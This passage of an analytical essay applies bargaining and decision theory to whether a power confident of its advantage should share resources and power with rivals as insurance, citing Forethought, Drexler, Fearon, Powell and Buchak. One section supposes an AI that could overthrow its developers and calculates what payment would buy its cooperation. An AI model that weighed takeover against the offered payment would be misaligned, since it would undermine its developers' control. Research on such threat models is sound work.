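The stronger side's demands rise slowly at first. An even split is worth about 3.7 to the United States, more than the race is worth if p is below about 92.5 percent. So a power that is nine times as likely to win as its rival should still accept half. If p were 99 percent, it would insist on about 91 percent of the total.

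Forethought defines the surplus from a deal as whatever remains after each side has received its certainty equivalent:

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 37% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 9% |

Two sides with logarithmic values can also be very overconfident and still reach a deal. When two sides with linear values are each 70 percent sure of winning, they cannot agree on any division. With logarithmic values, each would accept 631 units, so they could easily agree. If both are equally confident, a deal becomes impossible only when each puts its chances above 92.5 percent.

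The quantities in the model are arbitrary, though, and the logarithm is an assumption about what governments want. Much of what follows depends on whether that assumption is good.

### Why the surplus shrinks with delay

Forethought also uses the model to argue that the two powers should make a deal as early as possible. The surplus is largest at even odds and falls faster and faster as p approaches 0 or 1. A side that updates its beliefs correctly can't expect its estimate of p to rise or fall on average, because if it did, it would already have changed the estimate. But a shift in p toward 0 or 1 reduces the surplus by more than an equal shift the other way increases it, so new information shrinks the surplus on average.

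Suppose p is 90 percent today, and next year's news will move it to 81 or 99 percent with equal probability. The surplus is 6,016 units now. Next year it will be either 8,256 or 879, which averages about 4,570.

Forethought shows that if the two sides always divide the surplus in the same way, the stronger side has a reason to wait and the weaker side does not. In the example, with the surplus divided equally, the United States would get about 6,990 units today. If it waited, it would get either 5,870 or 9,560, a gamble with a certainty equivalent of about 7,490. China would get 3,010 today, but waiting is worth only about 1,350 to it.

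China can solve this problem by offering better terms now. Suppose the two sides sign today for the average of what they would have agreed next year, about 7,710 units for the United States and 2,290 for China. Both then do better than by waiting, because neither bears the risk of bad news.

This result holds only if both sides start with the same odds and revise them using the same information and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. Real rivals often don't meet these conditions. If China's leaders think the Americans are overconfident, they will expect the next piece of evidence to lower American demands and will prefer to negotiate afterwards. American leaders who privately expect a breakthrough will also want to wait. After Pylos, the Athenians thought they could have a treaty whenever they chose, so they saw no harm in delay.

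The model also leaves out anything the parties might learn about what they want. Forethought regards this as the main objection to early deals. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and knowing little about shares, sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums.

### How much different actors would concede

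The table below uses the same stakes, 10,000 units for winning and 1 for losing, and shows the highest confidence at which an actor would agree to give up a fixed share of the total.

| How the actor values resources | Gives up 50% | Gives up 10% | Gives up 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmically | 92.5% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Linearly | about 50% | about 90% | about 99% |
| By the square of the quantity | 25% | 81% | 98% |

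The linear row matches the earlier result that an actor with linear values should concede no larger a share than its probability of being wrong about its strength. An actor that is 95 percent sure of its strength would refuse to give up a tenth if its values were linear, but would accept if they were logarithmic. It would refuse to give up half in either case, so even strongly diminishing returns don't justify every concession.

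The logarithmic row follows from the break-even formula. An actor who gives up half of 10,000 units loses only 7.5 percent of the difference in value between winning and losing. The premium is therefore 0.075, and the break-even confidence is 1 − 0.075, or 92.5 percent.

That calculation depends on how much a loser keeps. If a defeated actor kept 100 units instead of 1, it would accept an even split only if it thought its chance of winning was at most 85 percent. If it kept 1,000 units, the limit would be 70 percent. A party that loses an election and can run again in four years is much closer to the 1,000-unit case than to Forethought's, so it has far less reason to seek a settlement as insurance than a warlord who expects to lose everything.

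In the other direction, the limit approaches 100 percent as the loser's holding approaches zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An actor with such values would accept any share, however small, to avoid any chance of ending up with nothing. Nobody behaves like this, since people accept small risks of death to travel to work. The logarithm is a reasonable approximation only if the loser keeps something, and anyone who uses it has to say how much.

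### If resources grow a thousandfold

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that the case for sharing becomes stronger when the total is about to grow enormously. He made this argument in a talk at the 2018 EA Global conference in London, and again in his essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. The title combines "utopia" with "Pareto improvement", the economist's term for a change that benefits someone and harms nobody. Drexler expects AI to make such growth possible, but the argument applies to growth from any source.

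Suppose two actors each hold half a unit and value resources logarithmically. If the total grows by 50 percent, an actor that takes half ends up with 1.5 times its original holding, while one that takes 90 percent ends up with 2.7 times and leaves its rival much poorer than before. If the total grows a thousandfold, taking half gives an actor 1,000 times its original holding and taking 90 percent gives it 1,800 times. Even a rival left with a tenth then has 200 times what it started with.

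Moving from 50 to 90 percent adds the same logarithmic value in both cases, about 0.26, but an actor risks more by trying for the larger share when growth is greater. If a failed attempt leaves the actor with its original half-unit, trying for 90 percent is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 41 percent after the small expansion, and above 92 percent after the thousandfold expansion.

Drexler goes further in the talk and says that the gains from trying to grab everything are negative once the risk of conflict is included. With these numbers, trying to take everything is worse than accepting half for any actor less than about 91 percent sure of success. An actor that is 95 percent sure would still try, unless it would lose more than the gains from growth if it failed. Drexler thinks it might lose more, since a conflict could end in global destruction.

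He also suggests that the logarithm understates how quickly people's interest in extra wealth declines. Someone living on $100,000 a year would want far more to double that income than to receive $200 million instead of $100 million, though the two steps are equal on a logarithmic scale. But he stresses that his argument applies to a single decision about the whole expansion. If growth comes in steps of 50 percent and the actor can choose again at each step, it will face the more tempting odds every time.

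Drexler recognises that some goods don't become more plentiful as wealth grows, including positional goods such as status, whose value depends on having more than other people. He expects abundance to ease rivalry over status to some degree, because the rich could stay relatively rich while everyone lived well. But he says the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". This is a serious gap in the case for inclusive settlements, because an actor that wants to shut its rivals out of government may want that kind of power.

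### Actors that don't mind the gamble

Some actors have good reasons to value resources linearly. A total utilitarian judges outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so if twice the resources can support twice as many good lives, they are twice as valuable to a total utilitarian, even on the scale of galaxies.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) compares an actor with linear values to one that is easily satisfied. Its example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips and has a 50 percent chance of overthrowing its developers. If the AI's values are linear, the developers would have to offer it more than half of the universe's resources to make cooperation the better choice.

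Suppose that the AI values w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. The AI thinks there is a 51 percent chance that humans would keep a promise to pay it. An offer of about $394 is then enough to make it cooperate. Even if its returns diminished ten thousand times more slowly, $3.94 million would be enough.

An actor like this compares its chance of winning with its chance of getting what the settlement promises, so the size of the share hardly matters to it. If it thought rebellion had a 52 percent chance of success and the promised payment only a 51 percent chance of arriving, no sum would persuade it to settle. Forethought therefore accepts that payments won't work with AIs that are nearly certain they could take over.

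People may resemble the satisfied AI more than the linear one. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that risk aversion is a large part of why humans so rarely try to take over the world. Tomasik notes that many egoists might want only one immortal copy of themselves, which would take very little of the cosmos's resources.

An actor with linear values can still gain by settling with a risk-averse rival. Tomasik compares this to an insurance company, which hardly cares about the risk on any one policy and profits from customers who want to avoid risk. Suppose that the United States in the earlier model had linear values and a 90 percent chance of winning. It would accept 9,000 units or more, while China, with logarithmic values, would accept as little as 2.5 units. Any settlement in which the United States gave up between 2.5 and 1,000 units would leave both sides better off. But the stronger side would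 then be selling insurance. It would share because its rival will accept less than it could expect to win on average in return for safety, and it would do so even if it had no particular fear of being weak.

Tomasik also describes an agent with increasing returns. It values a happy brain in proportion to the square of the brain's size, and it wants to turn all available matter, M, into one brain. A 50 percent chance of getting all the matter is worth M²/2 to this agent, while half the matter for certain is worth only M²/4, so it prefers the gamble. As the table shows, it would accept an even split only if its chance of winning were 25 percent or less.

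Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, but ordinary politics has a milder version. In a legislature that decides everything by simple majority, a party gains very little by going from 40 to 49 percent of the seats and a great deal by going from 49 to 51. A few more seats in opposition are therefore poor insurance for it. It would get more from guarantees that don't depend on seats, such as a veto or constitutional rights.

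### Rules that don't weight outcomes by probability alone

So far, risk aversion has come only from diminishing returns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes another source. One person loves coffee but can't tolerate more than one cup. Another enjoys every cup equally but wants to be sure of getting some. Both prefer one certain cup to a coin toss between none and two, and standard expected utility theory treats them alike, even though only the first has diminishing returns.

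The encyclopedia also cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, which shows that diminishing returns explain everyday caution poorly. If people maximise expected utility and would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 however rich they were, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. So a government's caution about small risks is little evidence of how it values world supremacy.

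Several other decision rules give bad outcomes more influence. They are easiest to compare using the earlier example in which exclusion yields 1 if the actor is strong and 0 if it is weak, while inclusion yields 0.9 if it is strong and 0.5 if it is weak.

Under *maximin*, the actor picks the option with the best worst outcome. The worst outcome is 0.5 with inclusion and 0 with exclusion, so the actor includes its rivals however confident it is. It would do the same if it had to give up 90 percent of everything when strong to guarantee itself only 1 percent when weak. Maximin is more defensible when an actor has no idea of the probabilities. Buchak (2017) explains in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* that Rawls relied on maximin because he thought people behind the veil could not assign probabilities. Maximin doesn't always favour sharing. If rivals might use their share to destroy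 the actor, the worst outcome could be worse with inclusion than with exclusion.

A less extreme version suits an actor that can narrow the odds to a range. Suppose its intelligence agencies put the chance that its advantage is real between 70 and 99 percent, with 90 percent as the best estimate. At 90 percent, exclusion is better, by 0.90 to 0.86. But if the actor judges each option by its lowest expected value across the range, inclusion is better, by 0.78 to 0.70. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a compromise that takes a weighted average of the expected value at the best estimate and the lowest expected value. Under that rule, the actor here should include its rivals unless it gives the best estimate more than two-thirds of the weight.

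Under *minimax regret*, the actor chooses the option that minimises the largest amount by which it could fall short of the best available choice. If it excludes its rivals and turns out to be weak, its regret is the payout, 0.5. If it includes them and turns out to be strong, its regret is the premium, 0.1. The rule therefore favours including them, as it does whenever the payout exceeds the premium. An expected-value calculation would give the same recommendation at even odds, so an actor with good evidence of a 99 percent chance of success would be ignoring that evidence if it followed this rule.

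Buchak defends a rule called *risk-weighted expected utility*, which keeps the probabilities but lets the actor decide how much weight to give the better outcomes. The actor starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a function r(p) of its probability. Her example of a cautious person uses r(p) = p². With 90 percent confidence, the weight is 0.81. Exclusion is worth 0.81 and inclusion is worth 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.4 = 0.824, so the actor includes its rivals even though excluding them has the higher ordinary expected value. In the break-even formula, r(p) simply replaces p.

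| Rule | When the actor should exclude its rivals in this example |
|---|---|
| Expected value | Above 83% confidence |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² (cautious) | Above 91% |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = √p (adventurous) | Above 69% |
| Maximin | Never |
| Minimax regret | Never |

Buchak holds that a wide range of attitudes to risk is rational, but that some are too extreme. Someone who never drives because of the risk of an accident may be consistent but still unreasonable.

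Critics of such rules object that people who follow them may make plans they later refuse to carry out, and may turn down free information. A government that did so might decline a reliable report on its own strength and miss a chance to correct an overestimate. Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the rules are also unnecessary, because orthodox expected utility theory can accommodate all the same preferences. If he is right, the two theories may lead a cautious actor to the same decision and differ only in how they explain it.

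### Choosing on behalf of others

Leaders who bid for sole power also gamble with their followers' future, and they might prefer more or less risk than their followers would. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) distinguishes three positions on which attitude to risk a decision-maker should apply: they may use any rational attitude, they must use a particular one, or they must defer to the person affected. The paper finds no agreement among philosophers and no conclusive argument for any position.

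Buchak thinks that when we choose for other people, we should defer to their attitudes to risk if we know them and otherwise choose cautiously. She imagines an acquaintance with a painful shoulder, equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle slightly. You might reasonably risk heat on yourself, but Buchak says you should give your acquaintance ice. She would still recommend ice if most people would choose heat, as long as a sizeable minority would not.

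If this reasoning extends to whole populations, a leader needs more than majority support to justify a gamble for supremacy. But extending it is difficult. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* argues that Buchak's method for combining many people's interests can recommend choices that every one of them would reject. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* also reports Scharding's more permissive proposal to allow public risks that are acceptable to someone with the population's average attitude to risk.

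Others disagree about whether leaders may depart from their people's attitudes to risk when they know them. Luc Bovens thinks it reasonable to be more cautious on other people's behalf than those people would be for themselves, because the decision-maker is responsible if things go badly. Hecht argues that when a person's attitude to risk is unknown, a gamble can be permissible if it gives that person a chance of a minimally decent life. On that view, the leaders of an oppressed people might have more reason to gamble than the leaders of a comfortable one, who can secure decent lives for their people by settling.

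Experiments don't show that people are consistently more careful with others' interests than with their own. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference in risk-taking between choices for oneself and choices for others. People were more cautious for others in medical decisions and less cautious in interpersonal ones. In *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making*, risk-averse participants took more risks for strangers than for themselves, and risk-seeking participants took fewer. These decisions are very different from one about war or sole rule, but the results give little reason to expect that responsibility alone will make a reckless leader prudent.

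A leader can't justify a bid for sole power by its average outcome either, because everyone on the same side wins or loses together, usually only once. A health service can maximise expected benefits because it makes thousands of separate decisions, so good and bad luck will roughly cancel out across its patients.

Leaders may also face very different outcomes from the people they represent. A general who would rule after a victory and could flee abroad after a defeat needs insurance much less than the soldiers and civilians who would stay behind. A leader who expects to be prosecuted under any settlement that restores the courts may prefer to fight on at odds that nearly all those soldiers and civilians would refuse.

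## What does inclusion cost if the advantage is real?

Even a leader who shares every danger with his people needs to know how much his side would give up by settling if it really is stronger. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler imagines two great powers that each choose between seeking domination and cooperating on secure defences. Winning a contest for domination is worth 100, losing is worth −100, and mutual cooperation is worth 95 to each side. With these numbers, a power should try for domination only if it is more than 97.5 percent sure of winning. The threshold would fall to 90 percent if cooperation were worth 80, and to 75 percent if it were worth 50.

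Drexler bases the figure of 95 on the material abundance he expects from AI. He concedes that the figure may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" and the recovery of sacred national soil. A side that shares might also lose far more than 5 percent for more ordinary reasons.

### A small fraction of a vast total

For an actor with linear values, such as a total utilitarian, giving up 1 percent of a vast total to include its rivals is a vast loss. But what it stands to lose by excluding them and failing grows in proportion, so the size of the total doesn't change how confident it must be in its advantage for exclusion to break even. The size does matter for deciding how much to spend on finding out whether the advantage is real, because even a very large investigation would use far less than 1 percent of a vast total.

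How much an actor gives up by including rivals depends more on what the rivals want. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a future in which most people hold common-sense values and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its idea of utopia and leave every other accessible galaxy to the utilitarians, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. A utilitarian actor with a real advantage could therefore satisfy such rivals by giving up one galaxy.

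Rivals with linear values of their own are much harder to satisfy. Similar aims don't necessarily help. In one of Forethought's examples, two people both care about worship but are devoted to different gods. Each has less to gain from bargaining with the other than with someone who cares mainly about the environment. People may settle today for the basic goods they lack, but once they are very rich they may want things they can never have enough of.

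Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* might seem to show that even actors with linear values can gain at least as much from wide sharing as they give up. It describes a million people who each own a galaxy and value simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as some good that everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. If they all agree to produce the shared good, each gets a million galaxies of it instead of one galaxy of simulations, and so is a thousand times better off.

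However, an actor that could take all million galaxies could fill them with simulations of itself and get a thousand times as much value as the agreement offers. Forethought recognises that a dictator with these values would not fund the shared good, and its case for distributing power widely is about how well the future goes, not what the strongest party should want. The strongest party gives up less by including others only if its aims are widely shared. If it values its rivals' spending half as much as its own, it effectively gets back half of what it gives away.

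### Many small shares

An actor that gives fifty parties 1 percent each gives away half of the total. If inclusion would also leave the actor with half of the total when it has overestimated its power, the break-even point is only 50 percent confidence in its advantage.

The insurance argument doesn't support such generosity, because most of those parties will never be able to defeat the actor. Suppose the actor is 90 percent confident of its strength and thinks each of its fifty rivals has a 0.2 percent chance of beating it. If including the eventual winner would get the actor half the total, each rival is worth a share of about 0.11 percent, and all fifty together are worth 5.6 percent. A single rival with a 10 percent chance of winning would also be worth 5.6 percent.

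The actor can respect this limit by capping the total. It could set aside 5 percent for all its rivals together, so that each newcomer reduces the other recipients' shares and not the actor's. A cap also prevents a party entitled to a fixed 1 percent from doubling its income by splitting in two. But the recipients would then have a reason to keep newcomers out, and a rival that expected to win more by fighting would reject its share.

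### Votes and vetoes

An actor can lose much more by giving rivals a right to take part in decisions than by giving them a share of resources. Suppose a rival owns 1 percent of a territory worth 1 unit and can veto joint projects, and a new joint project would add 9 units. If the two sides split the gain evenly, the rival gets 4.5 units and ends up with about 45 percent of the new total. If fifty rivals had vetoes and everyone took an equal part of the gain, the actor would get less than 0.2 units.

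Forethought points out that majority voting lets a majority ban things it cares little about but a minority values highly. If an actor had 95 percent of the land but only one vote among 51, its neighbours could outlaw the main thing it wanted the land for.

The actor would give up less with a narrower veto that let each rival block changes to its own guarantees, such as a law confiscating its territory, but not projects elsewhere. This would keep most of the protection, because a party that fears losing everything cares mainly about confiscation. It might also make the settlement more stable. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, conjectures that a division will last if changing it requires both sides' consent and neither side would rather fight than accept it.

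### Shares that become power

A share can also grow after the actor has granted it, because its holder can turn land, money and factories into military strength. Fearon models two states that repeatedly divide territory, where each division sets their chances of winning a war in the next period. Neither state can commit to not demanding more once it is stronger. Powell (2006) cites the fate of Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis as an example of bargaining over something that affects future power.

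*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) uses a model with two periods. Suppose that full control is worth 1 in each period and that a war would reduce the actor's payoff by 0.1. The actor would certainly win a war in the first period, so its rival would submit without a fight, and excluding the rival would bring the actor 2 in total. The actor gives the rival 5 percent instead.

In the second period the rival seizes more territory, and the actor must accept the loss or fight. If the original 5 percent has given the rival a 30 percent chance of winning, war is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the actor. The rival can therefore hold 40 percent of the territory without provoking a war. The actor gets 0.95 + 0.6 = 1.55 over the two periods, which is 22.5 percent less than the 2 it would get from holding all the territory in both.

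| Rival's position in the second period | Share it can hold | Premium over both periods | Break-even confidence if the payout is half the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the original deal | 5% | 5% | 91% |
| No chance of winning a war | 10% | 7.5% | 87% |
| 10% chance of winning | 20% | 12.5% | 80% |
| 30% chance of winning | 40% | 22.5% | 69% |

Even a rival with no chance of winning can take 10 percent, because the actor would lose more than it gained in a war to recover less than that. Fearon likewise finds that some holdings are too small to be worth crushing their owner for.

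Over many periods, the stronger bargainer can take territory a little at a time, which the economist Thomas Schelling called salami tactics. Suppose that war would hurt the weaker bargainer as much as losing one period's use of the whole territory, and that both sides value each period at 90 percent of the one before. If territory had no effect on strength, the stronger bargainer could take an extra 10 percent at once and would then stop. If each side's chance of winning instead equals its share of the territory, the weaker side resists harder because every loss makes it more vulnerable. It will give up only 1 percent at a time, but the demands continue until it has nothing left.

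The long-run result in Fearon's model depends on how much a little extra territory changes the odds when the two sides are nearly equal. If it changes them a lot, which he calls offence dominance, the state that starts well ahead eventually absorbs most or all of the other. If it changes them only slightly, which he calls defence dominance, almost any starting division moves towards a rough balance.

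Neither result fits the insurance argument very well. Under offence dominance, a strong actor can later take back what it gave, so it loses little by settling, but the settlement protects nobody. Under defence dominance, a rival's 5 percent of the territory may grow to nearly half. In one version of the model, a state with 5 percent has a 27.5 percent chance of winning a war, so it will soon want more.

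Some assets also suddenly change a state's odds of winning a war. Fearon's examples are the far bank of a river and strategic high ground such as the Golan Heights, and Chadefaux adds a country's first nuclear weapon. A state may prefer war to giving up such an asset, however small it is, so a settlement that requires little sacrifice has to leave these assets out.

### Shares without the means of attack

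Chadefaux suggests separating benefits, such as income, from capabilities, such as warships. In his model, states that can bargain over both always find a peaceful settlement if benefits and capabilities don't affect each other, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. An actor might therefore promise a rival a generous income on condition that the rival doesn't build an army.

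States have made bargains of this kind. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their fleets, and the agreement involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, put French and German production of coal and steel, both essential for war, under a common authority. The authority could impose fines but could not physically enforce them. Its main contribution to security was early warning, since a country secretly rearming would have had to break detailed rules. Meanwhile, Germany's economy could grow freely.

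Benefits are hardest to separate from capabilities when they take the form of money, which can buy either comfort or weapons. Chadefaux shows that when benefits and capabilities are the same thing, war can return if one side cares more about the future than the other. A rival may also refuse to disarm to reassure the actor because disarming would weaken it against its other neighbours. Its leaders may also face trouble at home. Many in the Japanese army thought Prime Minister Hamaguchi committed treason by signing a later naval agreement, and an assassin tried to kill him in 1930.

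An expiry date is another way to limit how much the actor gives up. If a settlement grants a rival a 10 percent share for the first ten years of a century, and every year counts equally, the actor gives up 1 percent of the century's total. But the actor needs insurance for as long as it might turn out to be weak, and a rival that knows its income will end has good reason to spend it on weapons before then.

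All these restrictions also apply to the actor if it turns out to be the weaker side. The stronger side gives up little by granting an income without an army, but the recipient may find that income hard to defend.

### Can defence be secure when holdings are unequal?

Drexler thinks technology can remove much of this difficulty. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he claims without argument that defences can be stable even when holdings are very unequal, so one actor's wealth need not endanger another. He explains more in *Coercive Cooperation*, where he expects advanced AI to let states build defensive systems on a huge scale, using weapons whose functions are strictly limited and inspections that confirm those limits without exposing legitimate secrets. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that states are safest when defence has the advantage and they can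 tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

In Fearon's model, a state with linear values has no reason to attack if its chance of winning is no greater than the share it already holds plus an allowance for the cost of war. If one side holds 95 percent and war costs little, the claim requires that the smaller side have at most about a 5 percent chance of conquering the larger, and the larger side at most about a 95 percent chance of conquering the smaller.

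The defence dominance in Fearon's main model doesn't meet this condition, because in that model a small state that is hard to conquer is also good at conquering others. The advantage has to go to whichever side is defending. Fearon notes that such an advantage would widen the range of stable divisions. Even so, a small state that its neighbour could conquer with 94 percent probability would hardly feel secure, so real security requires much stronger defences than the model requires.

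Several other things would have to be true:

- Inspectors can detect the conversion of peaceful resources into weapons before the owner finishes it.
- Defences work against every serious form of attack, since a single cheap weapon with no answer would be enough to defeat them.
- Whoever runs the inspections can't use them to dominate everyone else.

The last condition may be the hardest to meet. Drexler writes that advanced AI resources, "properly positioned, can thwart anything". His example is systems that monitor gene synthesis everywhere to prevent an engineered pandemic. He admits that intervention on this scale suggests dystopian possibilities. An organisation able to stop any laboratory in the world would hold much of the power that the settlement was supposed to divide.

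Distance might help protect unequal holdings. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that ships invading another galaxy would have to carry fuel to slow down, plus more fuel to accelerate that fuel. But projectiles that don't need to stop are much more efficient. A small power that couldn't capture its neighbour's territory might therefore still be able to threaten to destroy it.

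Drexler's claim is a forecast about systems nobody has built. It could be right, but an actor choosing today should not treat it as grounds for expecting a 5 percent premium.

### Rivals with atrocious or limitless aims

Some rivals would use even a small, unarmed share for things the actor considers atrocious, which makes the premium larger than the share. Suppose a rival would use 1 percent of the total to do harm that the actor considers ten times as bad as the good the actor could have done with it. The actor loses the 1 percent and suffers harm equivalent to losing another 10 percent, so the premium is 11 percent. If the payout is half of the total, the break-even confidence falls from 98 to 82 percent.

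A rival could exploit this even if it had no interest in the atrocity itself. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her resources. On views that give bad outcomes more weight than good ones, carrying out a few such threats could cancel most of the value of the future. Forethought is not sure that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented these threats, or that it would last.

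The usual remedy is to limit what recipients may do with their shares, for example by banning torture everywhere. The list has to be short, because strong rivals will refuse to give up what they value most, and the actor will have to live under the same rules if it turns out to be weak. The actor is much safer banning practices that nearly everyone finds abhorrent than banning whatever it dislikes.

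Rivals that want to expand without limit are another problem. In his talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes "locust-like" values, whose holders want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Most competitors would agree to avoid a wasteful race because they want the resources for something else, but locusts want the waste itself, so no bargain can persuade them to avoid the race.

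Giving such a party only a small initial share offers limited protection against it. If it starts with 1 percent of the total and grows by 3 percent a year while everyone else grows by 2 percent, its share will equal everyone else's combined in about 470 years. A government may not mind that, but an actor that cares about the distant future would.

Carlsmith discusses limits on reproduction, space colonisation and military build-up as possible remedies. He thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of such control over locust-like values, but he finds the prospect frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. One reader replied that there is about an 80 percent chance that space warfare favours defence. On that view, leaving locusts alone would lose about 20 percent of the future's value on average, which is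 a large premium even on a fairly optimistic estimate.

The insurance argument gives little reason to offer a locust a share, because a victorious locust would consume the actor's share along with everything else. An actor might still have to make concessions to a locust it couldn't defeat, but they would only gain it time and wouldn't protect its share if the locust later won. The argument gives more reason to include a cruel rival, because such a rival might keep its promises.

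### Which parties does the argument cover?

The insurance argument supports including a party only if it might one day be able to help or harm the actor. Forethought compares deals between great powers to mutual insurance, in which members pay into a common pot and can draw on it when they suffer a loss. The other members gain nothing by admitting someone who will certainly never have anything to pay in.

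A party that is weak alone may still matter as an ally. If the actor has 48 percent of all military strength and its main rival has 45 percent, a neutral state with the other 7 percent can decide which of them is stronger. Tom Davidson advises middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to use this kind of leverage while the United States still needs their help to stay ahead of China in AI. They would lose much of that leverage if the United States won decisively.

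Defenders of broad inclusion can reply that nobody knows which parties will matter later. This justifies including many more parties, but a party with only a tiny chance of mattering would get only a tiny share. If the total is enormous, that share could still be plenty for parties that are easy to satisfy, such as ordinary people who want long and comfortable lives.

But uncertainty doesn't help those who are certain to stay powerless. Forethought observes that oppressed groups have often won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others, and that chickens can do none of these things. Any reason to protect chickens has to come from concern for their welfare.

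Another reply is that stronger parties may be watching how the actor treats the weak, and they might intervene. Fearon suggests that small states sometimes fight hopeless wars because they expect other powers to come to their aid, and Britain and France did declare war when Germany invaded Poland in 1939. The actor's conduct might also set a precedent. An actor that doesn't know how weak it may turn out to be has some reason to support a general rule protecting even the very weak, provided stronger parties would follow it.

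Such observers can just as easily join in. In 1769, Russian victories over Turkey alarmed Austria, which feared for the balance of power. Chadefaux recounts that Russia looked for a way to compensate Austria and found one in Poland, which was in political turmoil. Russia, Austria and Prussia might have fought one another, but in the partition of 1772 each took a piece of Poland, which couldn't resist them.

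## Would the settlement protect a party that turns out to be weak?

An inclusive settlement protects a weak actor only if its stronger rivals keep their word. Several earlier examples set g, the value of being weak but included, at half of the total, but that is the promised share, and a weak actor could receive less.

Suppose that if the stronger party breaks its promise, the actor ends up exactly where exclusion would have left it, at d. The payout is then the promised gain multiplied by the chance that the stronger party keeps its word. With a promise of 0.5 and d = 0, the results are:

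| Chance that the promise holds | Payout | Break-even confidence, premium 0.1 | Break-even confidence, premium 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 83% | 98% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 71% | 96% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 33% | 83% |
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The case for inclusion disappears as g approaches d, however terrible defeat would be. But if the premium is very small, inclusion can be worthwhile even when an actor strongly distrusts its rivals. With a premium of 0.01, an actor that is 90 percent sure of its strength should still include its rivals if there is a one-in-five chance that they would honour the deal.

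A broken settlement can also leave the actor worse off than exclusion would have, for instance if the rival spent its share on weapons. If that outcome is worth −0.2 and the promise has a 20 percent chance of holding, the expected payoff is −0.06, so the actor loses by settling even if it turns out to be weak.

The rival is probably less likely to keep its promise the more the actor has overestimated its own strength, which is also when the actor most needs the protection. A rival that turns out to be only slightly stronger gains little by breaking the deal, but an overwhelmingly stronger one could take nearly everything.

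### Why a stronger party breaks its promise

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, considers two parties that divide a stream of benefits over many periods. Either can use force to secure an expected share of the whole stream, but force destroys some of it. Nobody can make the parties keep their promises, and one of them is about to become stronger. A deal can then fail even though both would prefer it to fighting:

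1. To keep the currently stronger party from fighting, the rising party must offer it at least as much as it could win by force.
2. The rising party can hand over at most everything available today, so it may have to promise the rest for later.
3. Once the rising party is strong, it can win a large share by force, and it will not accept less than that.
4. The declining party foresees this and doesn't believe the promise.
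5. It fights while it still has the advantage.

Fighting breaks out when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side gets what it could secure by force. For very patient states, an expected shift of about 11 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to cause war if war destroys a tenth of the benefits. If war destroys a fifth, the shift has to be 25 points. Powell finds the same mechanism in studies of coups and civil wars. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states would like the rising one to guarantee its future restraint, but both know the guarantee would be worthless.

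An actor with an illusory advantage is in a slightly different position because its power doesn't have to shift. It was weak from the start, and everyone finds out later. It therefore skips the last two steps. It trusts the settlement, and its rival breaks the deal for the reason given in the third step.

Suppose a settlement gives the actor half of the total. A crisis then reveals that its rival would win a war with 90 percent probability, and that the war would destroy a tenth of the total. The rival can expect 0.81 of the total from fighting and will insist on at least that much. The actor can expect 0.09 from fighting, so it can hope to keep between 0.09 and 0.19, regardless of the settlement's terms.

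If exclusion would have led to the same war, settling gains the actor at most 0.1, the amount the war would have destroyed, whatever the odds of winning. With a premium of 0.1, this limit lowers the break-even confidence from 83 to 50 percent. A settlement backed only by the two sides' own strength is therefore poor insurance unless fighting is very destructive. Powell compares such deals to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of going to court but is of little use if the loser can ignore the ruling.

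### If nobody tests the weakness

Inclusion can protect a weak actor even if nobody keeps their promises. If war destroys a tenth of what the parties are dividing, a rival that already holds 30 percent gains by fighting only if its chance of winning exceeds 33 percent, whereas a rival with nothing would fight at almost any odds. A contented rival may never challenge the actor, so the actor's weakness may never be exposed.

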